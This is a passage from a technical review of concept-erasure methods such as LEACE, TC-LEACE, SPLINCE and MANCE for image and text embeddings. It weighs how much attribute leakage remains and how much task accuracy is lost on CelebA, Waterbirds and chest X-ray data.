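Multiplying by a matrix keeps equal averages equal, so embeddings that are linearly guarded before CLIP's projection are still linearly guarded after it. The nonlinear result may not carry over, because the joint vector can contain less information about the attribute than the vector from which CLIP computes it, though never more. The matrix discards at least 256 dimensions, and CLIP isn't trained to keep features that don't help to match captions.

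SigLIP partly fills this gap. It has no separate final matrix, and He and colleagues used the output of its last layer, which SigLIP rescales to length one and compares with text. After LEACE, the attackers' average AUROC among images with the same task label was 0.899 for SigLIP and 0.900 for CLIP. So in at least one text-matched space, the attributes were still easy to recover after complete linear erasure.

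No known published study has tested what nonlinear probes recover after complete linear erasure on CLIP's joint embeddings, or on any embeddings with a text-defined direction removed. George and colleagues used nonlinear verifiers in CLIP's joint space, but only after removing label-fitted directions by ordinary projection. Zhao and colleagues used only linear probes, and say only that INLP, when run until its probe reaches chance, is designed to make the attribute linearly unpredictable.

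*CLIP-Lite* (2021) makes a stronger claim on less evidence. It projects a gender subspace out of image vectors and concludes that the result "does not encode the target bias". To check this, it measured how similar pictures of men and women were to ten male and ten female sentences, and the averages were roughly equal after the projection. Those sentences therefore no longer separate the two sets of pictures on average, but a trained probe, even a linear one, might still separate them.

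Text-defined removal is unlikely to do better than LEACE at hiding an attribute from a neural network. A text direction usually fits the labels less well, so removing it leaves some linear signal, and it changes the remaining directions no more than LEACE does. Training with captions also doesn't guarantee that an attribute is encoded linearly. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that a neural network could predict patients' race from unedited embeddings, while a linear probe failed for some of the models.

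### Whether a zero-shot classifier is affected

Nonlinear recovery doesn't affect zero-shot classification, because the zero-shot classifier is linear. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026), for example, the gender score of a photograph is the dot product of its vector with the difference between a male and a female prompt. After LEACE, this score has the same average for men and women on the fitting data, whatever the wording of the prompts. The classifier can't multiply two coordinates together, so it can't use a rule like the one in the four-point example.

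Linear erasure can also be enough when groups differ mostly in their average embeddings. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to the embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. Before erasure, the embeddings formed two clusters by language along the main direction of variation. Afterwards, the clusters merged. LEACE helped more on datasets where a single direction accounted for much of the variation. A user looking for related cases in either language would be little affected if a neural network could still identify the language.

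Even for a zero-shot classifier, equal average scores don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the waterbird score minus the landbird score is normally distributed with a mean of 1 on both backgrounds, but with a standard deviation of 1 over land and 2 over water. The classifier chooses "waterbird" whenever the difference is positive, so it does so for 84% of images over land and 69% of those over water. The background still affects the decisions, even though LEACE's guarantee holds. Image search adds another nonlinear step if it rescales the edited vectors to a fixed length, because a vector's length depends on the squares of its coordinates.

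Refitting a classifier on edited embeddings can bring back some of the bias that the edit removed. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT embeddings of biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between men and women. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The refitted classifier was still linear. LEACE makes the average embeddings for men and women equal across all the biographies, but they can still differ within a profession such as nursing.

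Adding a second stage can also bypass the guarantee. Belrose and colleagues note that a multiclass linear classifier's probabilities can leak the erased attribute to another classifier trained on them, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear. An adapter with a hidden layer is itself nonlinear. The successful attacker in the work by He and colleagues had layers of only 256 and 64 units, so even a small adapter could pick up the attribute if doing so helped with its task.

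Image generators and captioning models process an embedding in far more complicated ways than a probe does. Lin and colleagues describe their projection as removing the gender part of each vector and keeping the rest of its meaning. But even with every vector projected, LLaVA-1.5 used gendered words in most of its captions for images where gender was clear. The model may have used nonlinear traces of gender, but it may also have used linear ones, since Lin and colleagues removed only a few directions and did not test for linear guardedness.

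The objection fails for a hospital that shares its embeddings, because the hospital can't control what recipients do with them. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the attribute for some of the released images and can train any model on those. In their CelebA experiment, the attackers had about 23,000 labelled images, and someone with a few hundred might do much worse.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can prevent every nonlinear attacker from recovering an attribute without damaging the embedding, unless its designer knows in detail how the data were generated. An attribute could in principle be hidden in the embedding like an encrypted message, and they suspect that erasing it is at least as hard as extracting it. Existing nonlinear erasers aim only to defeat the probes that people train in practice.

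## Nonlinear erasers under a limit on collateral damage

To defeat the nonlinear probes that still succeed after LEACE, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for people with and without glasses. *MANCE*, published in July 2026, compares how much leakage different erasers leave under a fixed limit on damage.

### Matching whole distributions

The nonlinear eraser closest to plain projection is LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It looks for a projection that keeps r dimensions and makes the groups indistinguishable within them. To compare two groups, it uses a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

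MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between groups)

The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD lowers the MMD by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the matrix close to a projection. An optional first stage applies a version of LEACE to make the averages equal, which a low MMD doesn't guarantee.

The rank r sets the trade-off between leakage and damage. Lowering r deletes more directions, which can't add information about the attribute, so the lowest achievable leakage never rises. But it also removes more of the other information in the embedding. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best for every use.

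Whether a probe can still separate the groups also depends on which directions the projection keeps. In the earlier four-point example, one group lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we keep only the first coordinate, both groups take the values 1 and −1 equally often, so no probe can separate them. If we keep only the direction (1, 1), the first group lands at √2 and −√2 and the second at zero, so a nonlinear probe can still separate them perfectly.

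A user could use LEOPARD, like any projection, to edit CLIP's class prompts instead of the images, but Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it only on text embeddings.

Other nonlinear erasers are more flexible but harder to combine with CLIP. KRaM trains a neural network that spreads out the embeddings within each group. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that this network is invertible and that training only makes it nearly non-invertible, so it hides information without deleting it. Obliviator, a 2025 method by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, repeatedly trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between its output and the attribute. The output may have a different number of dimensions from the input, which would prevent direct comparison with CLIP's text vectors.

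### How MANCE edits an embedding

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar start from the hypothesis that real embeddings occupy a small, curved part of the space, called a manifold. An edit that stays near it should do less damage to other information. Their full method, MANCE++, works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of each group's embeddings and subtract one matrix from the other. Project out the two directions (eigenvectors) in which the groups' variances differ most.
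3. Train a small neural network to predict the attribute from the edited embeddings. For each image, compute the gradient, the direction in which the network's output rises fastest.
4. Find the image's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited embeddings, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. Keep only the part of the gradient along these directions, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary more. Call the resulting unit vector u.
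5. Replace x with x − λ(x · u)u. Choose λ so that the embedding moves by a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours, but never let λ exceed 64.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 60 rounds, training a new network only every eighth round.

Avitan and colleagues call step 2 covariance matching, but it deletes two directions and leaves the other differences in covariance unchanged. In the four-point example, it would delete (1, 1) and (1, −1), which removes the whole embedding, even though one coordinate could safely be kept. The loss matters far less in CLIP, where the step removes only two of 768 dimensions.

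Step 5 would be a projection if λ were 1, but in the experiments on text λ averaged about 29. At that value, the component along u changes sign and becomes 28 times as large. The loop therefore pushes each embedding a short distance past zero instead of removing a direction.

A new image needs no attribute label, but the eraser has to look up the image's neighbours among the stored originals. In a timing test on text embeddings, fitting and applying MANCE++ took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

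### Leakage at a fixed budget

Avitan and colleagues erased each of CelebA's 40 attributes in turn from CLIP ViT-B/32 vectors. These vectors have 768 dimensions, so they come from before the projection into the joint embedding, as do those of He and colleagues.

Leakage is the accuracy of a new network trained to predict the erased attribute from the edited vectors, minus the share of the most common answer. Damage is the drop in average accuracy of probes trained for five other attributes, the controls. The comparison sets limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points on this drop. An iterative eraser produces a new set of embeddings after each round, and the reported result is from the round with the least leakage within the limit. If no round stays within the limit, the method's average excludes the erased attribute.

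The comparison used two sets of controls. For the attribute "male", the five most correlated controls are wearing lipstick (a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value), heavy makeup, no beard, attractive and five o'clock shadow. The five least correlated are narrow eyes, blurry, straight hair, receding hairline and pale skin, none with a correlation above 0.10.

The table shows the results for a budget of 3 points. An attribute counts as "at chance" if the network's accuracy is within half a point of the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. IGBP, from *Shielded Representations*, is the nonlinear successor to INLP.

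| | Leakage in points, least correlated controls | At chance / within budget | Leakage in points, most correlated controls | At chance / within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.4 | 16 / 40 | 6.2 | 16 / 37 |
| INLP | 5.5 | 26 / 40 | 5.6 | 26 / 40 |
| IGBP | 5.3 | 13 / 40 | 5.6 | 13 / 40 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | 29 / 29 | 0.0 | 15 / 15 |
| MANCE, loop only | 1.3 | 35 / 40 | 2.9 | 30 / 40 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 39 / 40 | 2.6 | 28 / 34 |

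Obliviator's zeros cover only the attributes it could erase within the budget, which are fewer than half with correlated controls. MANCE++ can erase many more, but its lead over Obliviator depends on the budget. With correlated controls and a 1-point budget, MANCE++ reaches chance on 15 attributes, the loop alone on 23, INLP on 26 and Obliviator on 2. With a 10-point budget, MANCE++ reaches chance on 36 and Obliviator on 34.

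The 26 attributes counted for INLP were relatively easy, since LEACE had already left less than 5 points of leakage on each. Many of them, such as baldness and moustaches, are rare, so their leakage barely affects accuracy. Common attributes are a harder test, and the next table gives the leakage for seven of them, with a budget of 5 points for MANCE++.

| | LEACE | MANCE++, least correlated controls | MANCE++, most correlated controls |
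|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 40.0 | −0.3 | 28.7 |
| Male | 37.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Smiling | 30.3 | 0.0 | none within budget |
| Heavy makeup | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| High cheekbones | 21.7 | 0.0 | none within budget |
| Attractive | 15.3 | −0.3 | 15.3 |
| Mouth slightly open | 13.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

MANCE++ can hide gender from this network if the embedding has to keep only pale skin and narrow eyes readable, but it does no better than LEACE if lipstick and beards must stay readable. Lipstick, gender, makeup and attractiveness account for almost all of MANCE++'s average leakage of 2.5 points at this budget. Part of this failure is unavoidable, as with birds and their backgrounds, because lipstick itself predicts gender.

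To test the manifold hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues ran a version whose steps follow the whole gradient. With correlated controls and a 3-point limit on collateral damage, it stayed within the limit for only 20 attributes and brought 10 of them to chance. But this version also used one fixed λ for every image, taken from the text experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying near the manifold.

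The CelebA test used only 300 test images per attribute. A 1-point budget therefore allows 15 more mistakes across the five controls' 1,500 predictions, and "at chance" means a difference of at most one image. Avitan and colleagues also appear to have chosen the best round on the same test images, which favours methods with many rounds. Many of the leakage figures are exactly 0.0, probably because the network had so few training images that it gave every test image the same answer. Avitan and colleagues didn't measure how well the edited vectors still match text, and a retrained control probe can adapt to changes that a fixed class prompt can't.

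The same paper reports larger gains on text embeddings from 13 language models, where the attributes to erase were gender, safety and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). With collateral damage limited to 3 points, the average leakage was 18.6 points for LEACE, 4.0 for Obliviator and 0.0 for MANCE++. The Obliviator figure needs checking because two of the paper's tables disagree. In one, Obliviator stays within the limit in all 39 settings and is at chance in 13, while in the other it stays within the limit in only 13, with no leakage in any of them.

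### Attacks with other probes

MANCE trains against one kind of neural network, and its result is then evaluated with a network of the same kind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) describes a different eraser and tests its output with more thorough attacks, but only on text embeddings.

The encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from the code and the attribute's value. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding and statistical dependence between the code and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it.

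On biographies embedded with BERT, this eraser reduced a network's accuracy at recognising gender to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Another network could still identify the profession 74% of the time. At about the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels during training. The results are slightly optimistic for every method, because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

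They then attacked the codes with a second neural network, an RBF-kernel SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the biographies, these classifiers recovered gender with accuracy 0.6 to 3.1 points above the baseline. On tweets with sentiment labels, none recovered the writer's dialect more than one point above the baseline. On a third dataset, the nearest-neighbour classifier did clearly better than the network.

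Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence between code and attribute without training a probe. They measured it on new examples and checked whether it was unusually high compared with the values from 500 random shuffles of the attribute labels. If code and attribute were independent, about one test in 20 would be positive by chance. With 1,000 examples per test, none of the 20 tests on either tweet dataset was positive. With 5,000, 13 were positive on one dataset and 10 on the other. Some information about the attribute therefore remained, but an attacker would need thousands of examples to detect it.

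An attacker who knows how an eraser works may be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this on the internal states of a language model. One edit matched the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states, which lowered the accuracy of new toxicity probes from 86.8% to 71.3%. But the edit was invertible, and undoing it raised accuracy to 84.9%. Their own edit passes through the smaller code and has no inverse, so probe accuracy stayed at 77.1%. Avitan and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could undo the many small steps of MANCE.

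### The most that an erased embedding can keep

How much information must perfect erasure destroy? Simai and colleagues give an answer for embeddings with a finite number of possible values. Let X be the original embedding, C the attribute and Z the erased code. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures in bits how much Z reveals about X, and the entropy H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C. If Z is computed from X and is independent of C, then

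I(X; Z) = I(X, C; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first step holds because C adds nothing about Z once X is known. The second splits the information into two parts, and I(C; Z) is zero because Z and C are independent. The final term can't be negative, so no erased code can keep more than H(X | C). A code reaches this limit only if a decoder can rebuild X exactly from Z and C, which is why Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder.

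If the embedding fully determines the attribute, the limit equals H(X) − H(C). Perfect erasure then removes at least H(C) of information, which is one bit for an attribute that half the images have. One bit is a tiny part of the information in an embedding, but the limit can't always be achieved.

Suppose that half of the people are women, whose pictures come in three equally likely types, and half are men, whose pictures come in two equally likely types. An eraser can keep at most (log₂3 + 1)/2 ≈ 1.29 bits. An eraser without randomness can only merge types, and each code it assigns must be equally common among women and men. A code can cover 1/3, 2/3 or all of the women's pictures, but only 1/2 or all of the men's. Every picture must therefore get the same code, and nothing survives. An eraser that assigns the women's third type to one of two codes at random keeps about 0.83 bits. An eraser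 can reach the full limit only if the types in the two groups have the same set of probabilities.

Reaching the limit also doesn't guarantee that the surviving information is useful. Suppose embeddings record only gender and hair colour, and blond and dark hair are equally common in both genders. An eraser could give one code to blond women and dark-haired men, and another to dark-haired women and blond men. The code is independent of gender and keeps one bit, the most possible, but it reveals hair colour only to someone who already knows the gender. This eraser would fail to hide gender if blond hair were rarer than dark hair, because each code would then be more common in one gender than the other. Simai and colleagues assume no such symmetry exists for their results on changing an attribute's value.

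Their main theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. They relaxed this assumption in a simulation with three content coordinates, one of which increasingly determined the attribute. A neural network's accuracy at recovering the attribute from the code stayed near chance throughout, and the two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly readable. The coordinate tied to the attribute became harder to recover as the connection grew stronger.

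## Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the task

Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which drains the air and is visible on the X-ray. The hospital wants to hide the tubes because they reveal that a patient has had invasive treatment. But most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so an embedding that helps detect pneumothorax also helps predict whether the patient has a tube.

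He and colleagues studied this case with CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand on which experts had outlined both pneumothoraces and tubes.

| Number of images | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, a gap of 77 percentage points. Pneumothorax classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut, so they can score well by detecting tubes and still miss pneumothorax in untreated patients.

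The main encoder, RAD-DINO, was trained on chest X-rays without any text. He et al. used LEACE to erase information about the tube from its embeddings. Their example of an attacker is a participating hospital that uses its own clinical records as training labels.

### What the diagnosis alone reveals

An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can already guess who has a tube, which He and colleagues call imputation. Take one image with a tube and one without, and guess that the tube belongs to the patient with a pneumothorax. The diagnosis points to the right image in 0.88 × 0.89, or about 78.4%, of such pairs and to the wrong one in 1.3%. In the other 20.3%, both patients have the same diagnosis, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.886. In general, if the task label is more common by β among images with the attribute, the label alone gives an AUROC of

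0.5 + β/2

which here is 0.5 + 0.77/2. This is the imputation ceiling. If the embedding contained nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, no attacker could exceed it. An attack that does exceed it therefore proves conditional leakage, but an attack that falls short proves nothing. The attacker may be poor at inferring the diagnosis from the embedding and still be good at telling treated from untreated patients who share one.

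He and colleagues measure conditional leakage by computing one AUROC among patients with a pneumothorax and another among those without, then averaging the two. They weight each AUROC by the number of image pairs in its group, where a pair is one image with a tube and one without. The attacker may know the diagnosis, but the diagnosis alone scores exactly 0.5 on this measure.

The weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few images. Each test fold has only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Because each of them pairs with 3,174 images that show neither, these 34 images carry slightly more than half of the weight in the conditional AUROC.

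### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

LEACE makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without a tube, across all diagnoses combined. A hospital that only wants to hide information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't already reveal needs the averages to match within each diagnosis instead. If the tube and pneumothorax are correlated, an embedding that meets both conditions can't support a linear pneumothorax detector.

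Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for patients without it, whether or not they have a tube. But 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, so their average score is 0.88, while images without a tube average 0.11. LEACE makes these two averages equal for every linear score, so it can't leave a score like this one in the embedding.

The law of total covariance gives the same result for the whole embedding E. Let Z be 1 for images with a tube and W be 1 for images with a pneumothorax. Write q for the share of images with a pneumothorax, and let the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to images with and without one. Each group has an average embedding μ, a share ρ of images with a tube, and a covariance c between the embedding and Z. Then

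Cov(E, Z) = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The terms with c₁ and c₀ measure the linear relationship between the embedding and the tube within each diagnosis. The last term arises only because the tube and the embedding both vary with the diagnosis.

Equal averages across all patients make the left side zero, and equal averages within each diagnosis make c₁ and c₀ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. But 39% of the patients with a pneumothorax have a tube, compared with 1% of the others, so ρ₁ − ρ₀ is 0.38 and μ₁ must equal μ₀. The average embedding is then the same with and without a pneumothorax, and no linear predictor of the disease beats a constant guess.

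This holds for the output of any eraser. He and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version. If an edited embedding is statistically independent of the tube, any score computed from it that carries information about the disease must also depend on the tube within at least one diagnosis. Nonlinear erasers that aim for complete independence therefore face the same conflict.

If the task and the attribute are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the conflict disappears, but conditional leakage may remain because LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued attribute, and c₁ and c₀ can point in different directions. Even an embedding that is fully independent of an attribute can reveal it to someone who knows the task label, as does the earlier code that grouped blond women with dark-haired men.

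### The X-ray embeddings after erasure

As on CelebA, the attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and He and colleagues used whichever did better on validation data. The last column of the table shows results for their own method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which erases the tube attribute within each diagnosis.

| AUROC, RAD-DINO embeddings | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
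|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE damaged the linear pneumothorax probe more than it did the attack. The probe lost 43% of its advantage over chance, while the attacker who knew the diagnosis lost 27% of theirs.

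After LEACE, the embeddings still contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. The attack's conditional AUROC is 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels in the attacker's training data within each diagnosis, the attack rarely exceeded 0.578. Two common checks would have suggested that these embeddings were safe. A linear probe for the tube scores exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE, as the theorem guarantees. The attack on all patients reaches only 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, which would wrongly suggest that it reveals no more than the diagnosis would.

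The results were similar for the other two encoders, the general-purpose DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, which learned to match biomedical images with text. After LEACE, the neural network attackers reached conditional AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.731, and the linear pneumothorax probes lost about 0.17. He and colleagues took BiomedCLIP's vectors from before the projection into the joint embedding, as they did with the ordinary CLIP model in their face experiments.

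The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital. Besides the 34 images per test fold, the attacker's validation data contained only one to nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore had to choose between the two attackers by their performance on all patients, and sometimes picked the one that was weaker within a diagnosis. They had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses, so its results are less independent than those from the held-out faces.

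### Why treated patients become harder to detect

The equal averages that LEACE enforces explain who loses. Suppose a pneumothorax raises a linear score by d, with or without a tube. Let m₀ be the average score of healthy lungs without a tube and m₁ that of healthy lungs with one. (Here "healthy" means only that there is no pneumothorax.) Images with a tube then average m₁ + 0.88d, and images without one average m₀ + 0.11d. LEACE makes these equal, so

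m₁ − m₀ = −0.77d

A tube therefore lowers the score by 0.77d, which cancels most of the increase from the disease. A treated patient with a pneumothorax averages only 0.23d above a healthy patient without a tube, while an untreated patient averages d above. Distinguishing an untreated pneumothorax from a healthy lung with a tube becomes easier, but few such pairs exist.

The AUROCs below show this pattern. Each one measures how well the linear probe distinguishes one kind of patient from patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

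| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

Before erasure, treated patients were easier to detect, presumably because the probe used the tube as a shortcut. Its pneumothorax score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909, above the imputation ceiling. After LEACE, the same kind of score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.569. Removing the shortcut was desirable, but LEACE also removed an association with the tube that any accurate diagnosis must have.

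The simple model predicts the damage fairly well. If the scores are normally distributed, shrinking the separation behind an AUROC of 0.808 to 23% of its original size gives an AUROC of 0.58, slightly below the observed 0.614. He et al. attribute such overestimates of the damage to LEACE equalising the averages only approximately on new patients. Comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without account for 0.128 of the total loss of 0.176. Their formula predicted 0.146 for these comparisons using only the unedited embeddings, so a hospital could roughly estimate the loss before erasing anything.

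The neural network avoids most of the loss because equal averages don't constrain it. Its AUROC for pneumothorax falls by only 0.021, and its score for the disease still predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.880. LEACE therefore mainly hurts honest users who train linear classifiers.

The same arithmetic applies to Waterbirds, where 85% of the training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, but only 1.6% of those with land backgrounds do. The gap is 0.84, even larger than for the X-rays. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* tested LEACE on this dataset, using features from a ResNet-50 image classifier instead of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. Going by the model above, waterbirds on water probably became the worst group, since the cancellation affects them as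 it does treated patients.

LEACE also left the background easy to identify. Linear probes trained separately for each bird type had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on water and land images) of 86% after LEACE, compared with 93% before.

The same work proposes training a small neural network to rearrange the embedding before LEACE, so that the erasure does less damage to the task. This raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5%, well above that of the unedited features. A user who accepts a nonlinear edit and has labels to train it can therefore avoid some of the damage from a linear eraser. But the linear probes for each bird type still reached 80%, and a nonlinear probe on all images reached 89%, almost the same as before any edit.

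### Erasing within each diagnosis

TC-LEACE makes c₁ and c₀ zero, instead of making the averages equal across all patients. It applies LEACE to a concept with two numbers per image, which are Z − ρ₁ and 0 for a patient with a pneumothorax, and 0 and Z − ρ₀ for a patient without one. The covariances of the embedding with these numbers are q c₁ and (1 − q) c₀, so erasing the concept removes exactly the linear information about the tube within each diagnosis.

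Fitting the eraser requires labels for both the tube and the disease on the same images. Once fitted, it is a single affine map that deletes at most two dimensions and needs neither label for a new X-ray. The edited embedding E′ still has an overall association with the tube,

Cov(E′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(E′, W)

which is the amount that the diagnosis alone would produce.

On the X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Part of this improvement could have come from leaving the tube available as a shortcut, but the probe was also better at detecting pneumothorax in patients without tubes, where that shortcut can't help (0.854 against 0.808 after LEACE). The conditional AUROC was almost the same as for LEACE (0.767 against 0.771), so most of the accuracy lost with LEACE brought no extra protection within a diagnosis.

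An audit that doesn't account for the diagnosis would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method, because the attack on all patients reaches 0.857 with TC-LEACE and 0.804 with the other method.

Neither method stopped the neural network from detecting the tube, and TC-LEACE did not fully prevent linear detection in new patients either. Within diagnoses, the logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). The difference came from patients without a pneumothorax, for whom the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube.

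He and colleagues checked this explanation by fitting the erasers on the same embeddings the hospital would release, which a hospital can do if it has labelled all of its images. They kept the attacker's training images separate.

| Attack on the tube, RAD-DINO | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no pneumothorax | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Logistic regression, pneumothorax | 0.530 | 0.483 |
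| Neural network, within diagnosis | 0.740 | 0.655 |

Sampling error therefore explains TC-LEACE's linear leakage on new patients, but only part of LEACE's. The covariance formula predicts the rest. Fitting TC-LEACE on the released images also weakened the neural network more than LEACE did. But He and colleagues ran this analysis after the main experiment and didn't report how well a pneumothorax probe works in this setting.

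### Preserving the task covariance

Another way to limit the loss of task information is to keep requiring equal averages across all patients but explicitly protect the task signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which removes the embedding's covariance with the attribute but leaves its covariance with the task label unchanged.

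For a two-valued attribute, SPLINCE differs from LEACE only in how it measures the amount to subtract. Let δ be the average embedding with the attribute minus the average without it, and let γ be the same difference for the task. Both methods have the form

r(x) = x − (u · (x − μ)) δ

with u · δ = 1, so that δ itself disappears. LEACE chooses the u that changes the embeddings least. SPLINCE adds the condition u · γ = 0, which leaves γ unchanged. The condition is impossible to meet if γ and δ are parallel, since removing one then removes the other.

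In a two-dimensional example, let δ = (1, 1), γ = (1, 0) and μ = 0, with the embeddings rescaled so that their covariance matrix is the identity. LEACE uses u = (0.5, 0.5) and SPLINCE uses u = (0, 1).

| | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding (x₁, x₂) becomes | ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2) | (x₁ − x₂, 0) |
| The task difference (1, 0) becomes | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

A linear classifier can learn the same rule from either result because both contain only the number x₁ − x₂, even though SPLINCE appears to preserve twice as much of the task's first coordinate. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for linear models retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the two methods differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for retrained linear classifiers. On Waterbirds, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via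 Topological Representations* reports a worst-group accuracy of 13.7% for both.

The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE can matter if the classifier is regularised or fixed. In the example, a classifier that computes x₁ − x₂ needs weights of (1, −1) after LEACE but only (1, 0) after SPLINCE, so a penalty on squared weights is twice as large after LEACE. A fixed classifier that adds the first coordinate to a third one, which neither edit changes, computes (x₁ − x₂)/2 + x₃ after LEACE and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ after SPLINCE. The third coordinate therefore counts for relatively more after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues test a case like this, in which the last layer of a Llama language model stays fixed.

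CLIP's zero-shot classifier is also fixed, because its weights come from the class prompts. SPLINCE would keep the average score difference between waterbirds and landbirds the same for any wording of the prompts, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. But because SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal and makes the average embeddings for the two backgrounds equal across all images, it must leave some linear information about the background within at least one bird type. On the ResNet-50 features, linear probes for each bird type predicted the background with about 86% accuracy after either SPLINCE or LEACE.

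### When subtraction adds information

Some edits make conditional leakage worse. One example is post-hoc orthogonalization, an earlier proposal for chest X-ray embeddings. It estimates how much the tube shifts the average embedding and subtracts that shift from the embedding of each image with a tube. Unlike a projection, it requires the tube label of every image the hospital releases.

Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate, which is 1 if the image shows a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so it contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The coordinate averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. The method subtracts the difference, 0.77, from the coordinate of every image with a tube.

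| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

The overall averages are now equal, but each combination of diagnosis and tube label has a different value, so the edit has added information about the tube label to the embedding. In real embeddings, the average difference between images with and without a tube includes 0.77 times the average difference between the diagnoses. Subtracting the tube difference makes a treated pneumothorax look less like an untreated one.

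He and colleagues measured this effect with a neural network attacker. The conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. A projection can't add information in this way because it applies the same function to every image, whatever its label.

### The cost for weaker correlations

Most pairs of attributes are less closely linked than a pneumothorax and its treatment. In the 85 CelebA pairs that He and colleagues tested, the gap β ranged in size from almost zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They divided the pairs into three groups by gap size, with average sizes of 0.013, 0.063 and 0.226, and measured the part of the AUROC loss that comes from comparing people who differ in the erased attribute.

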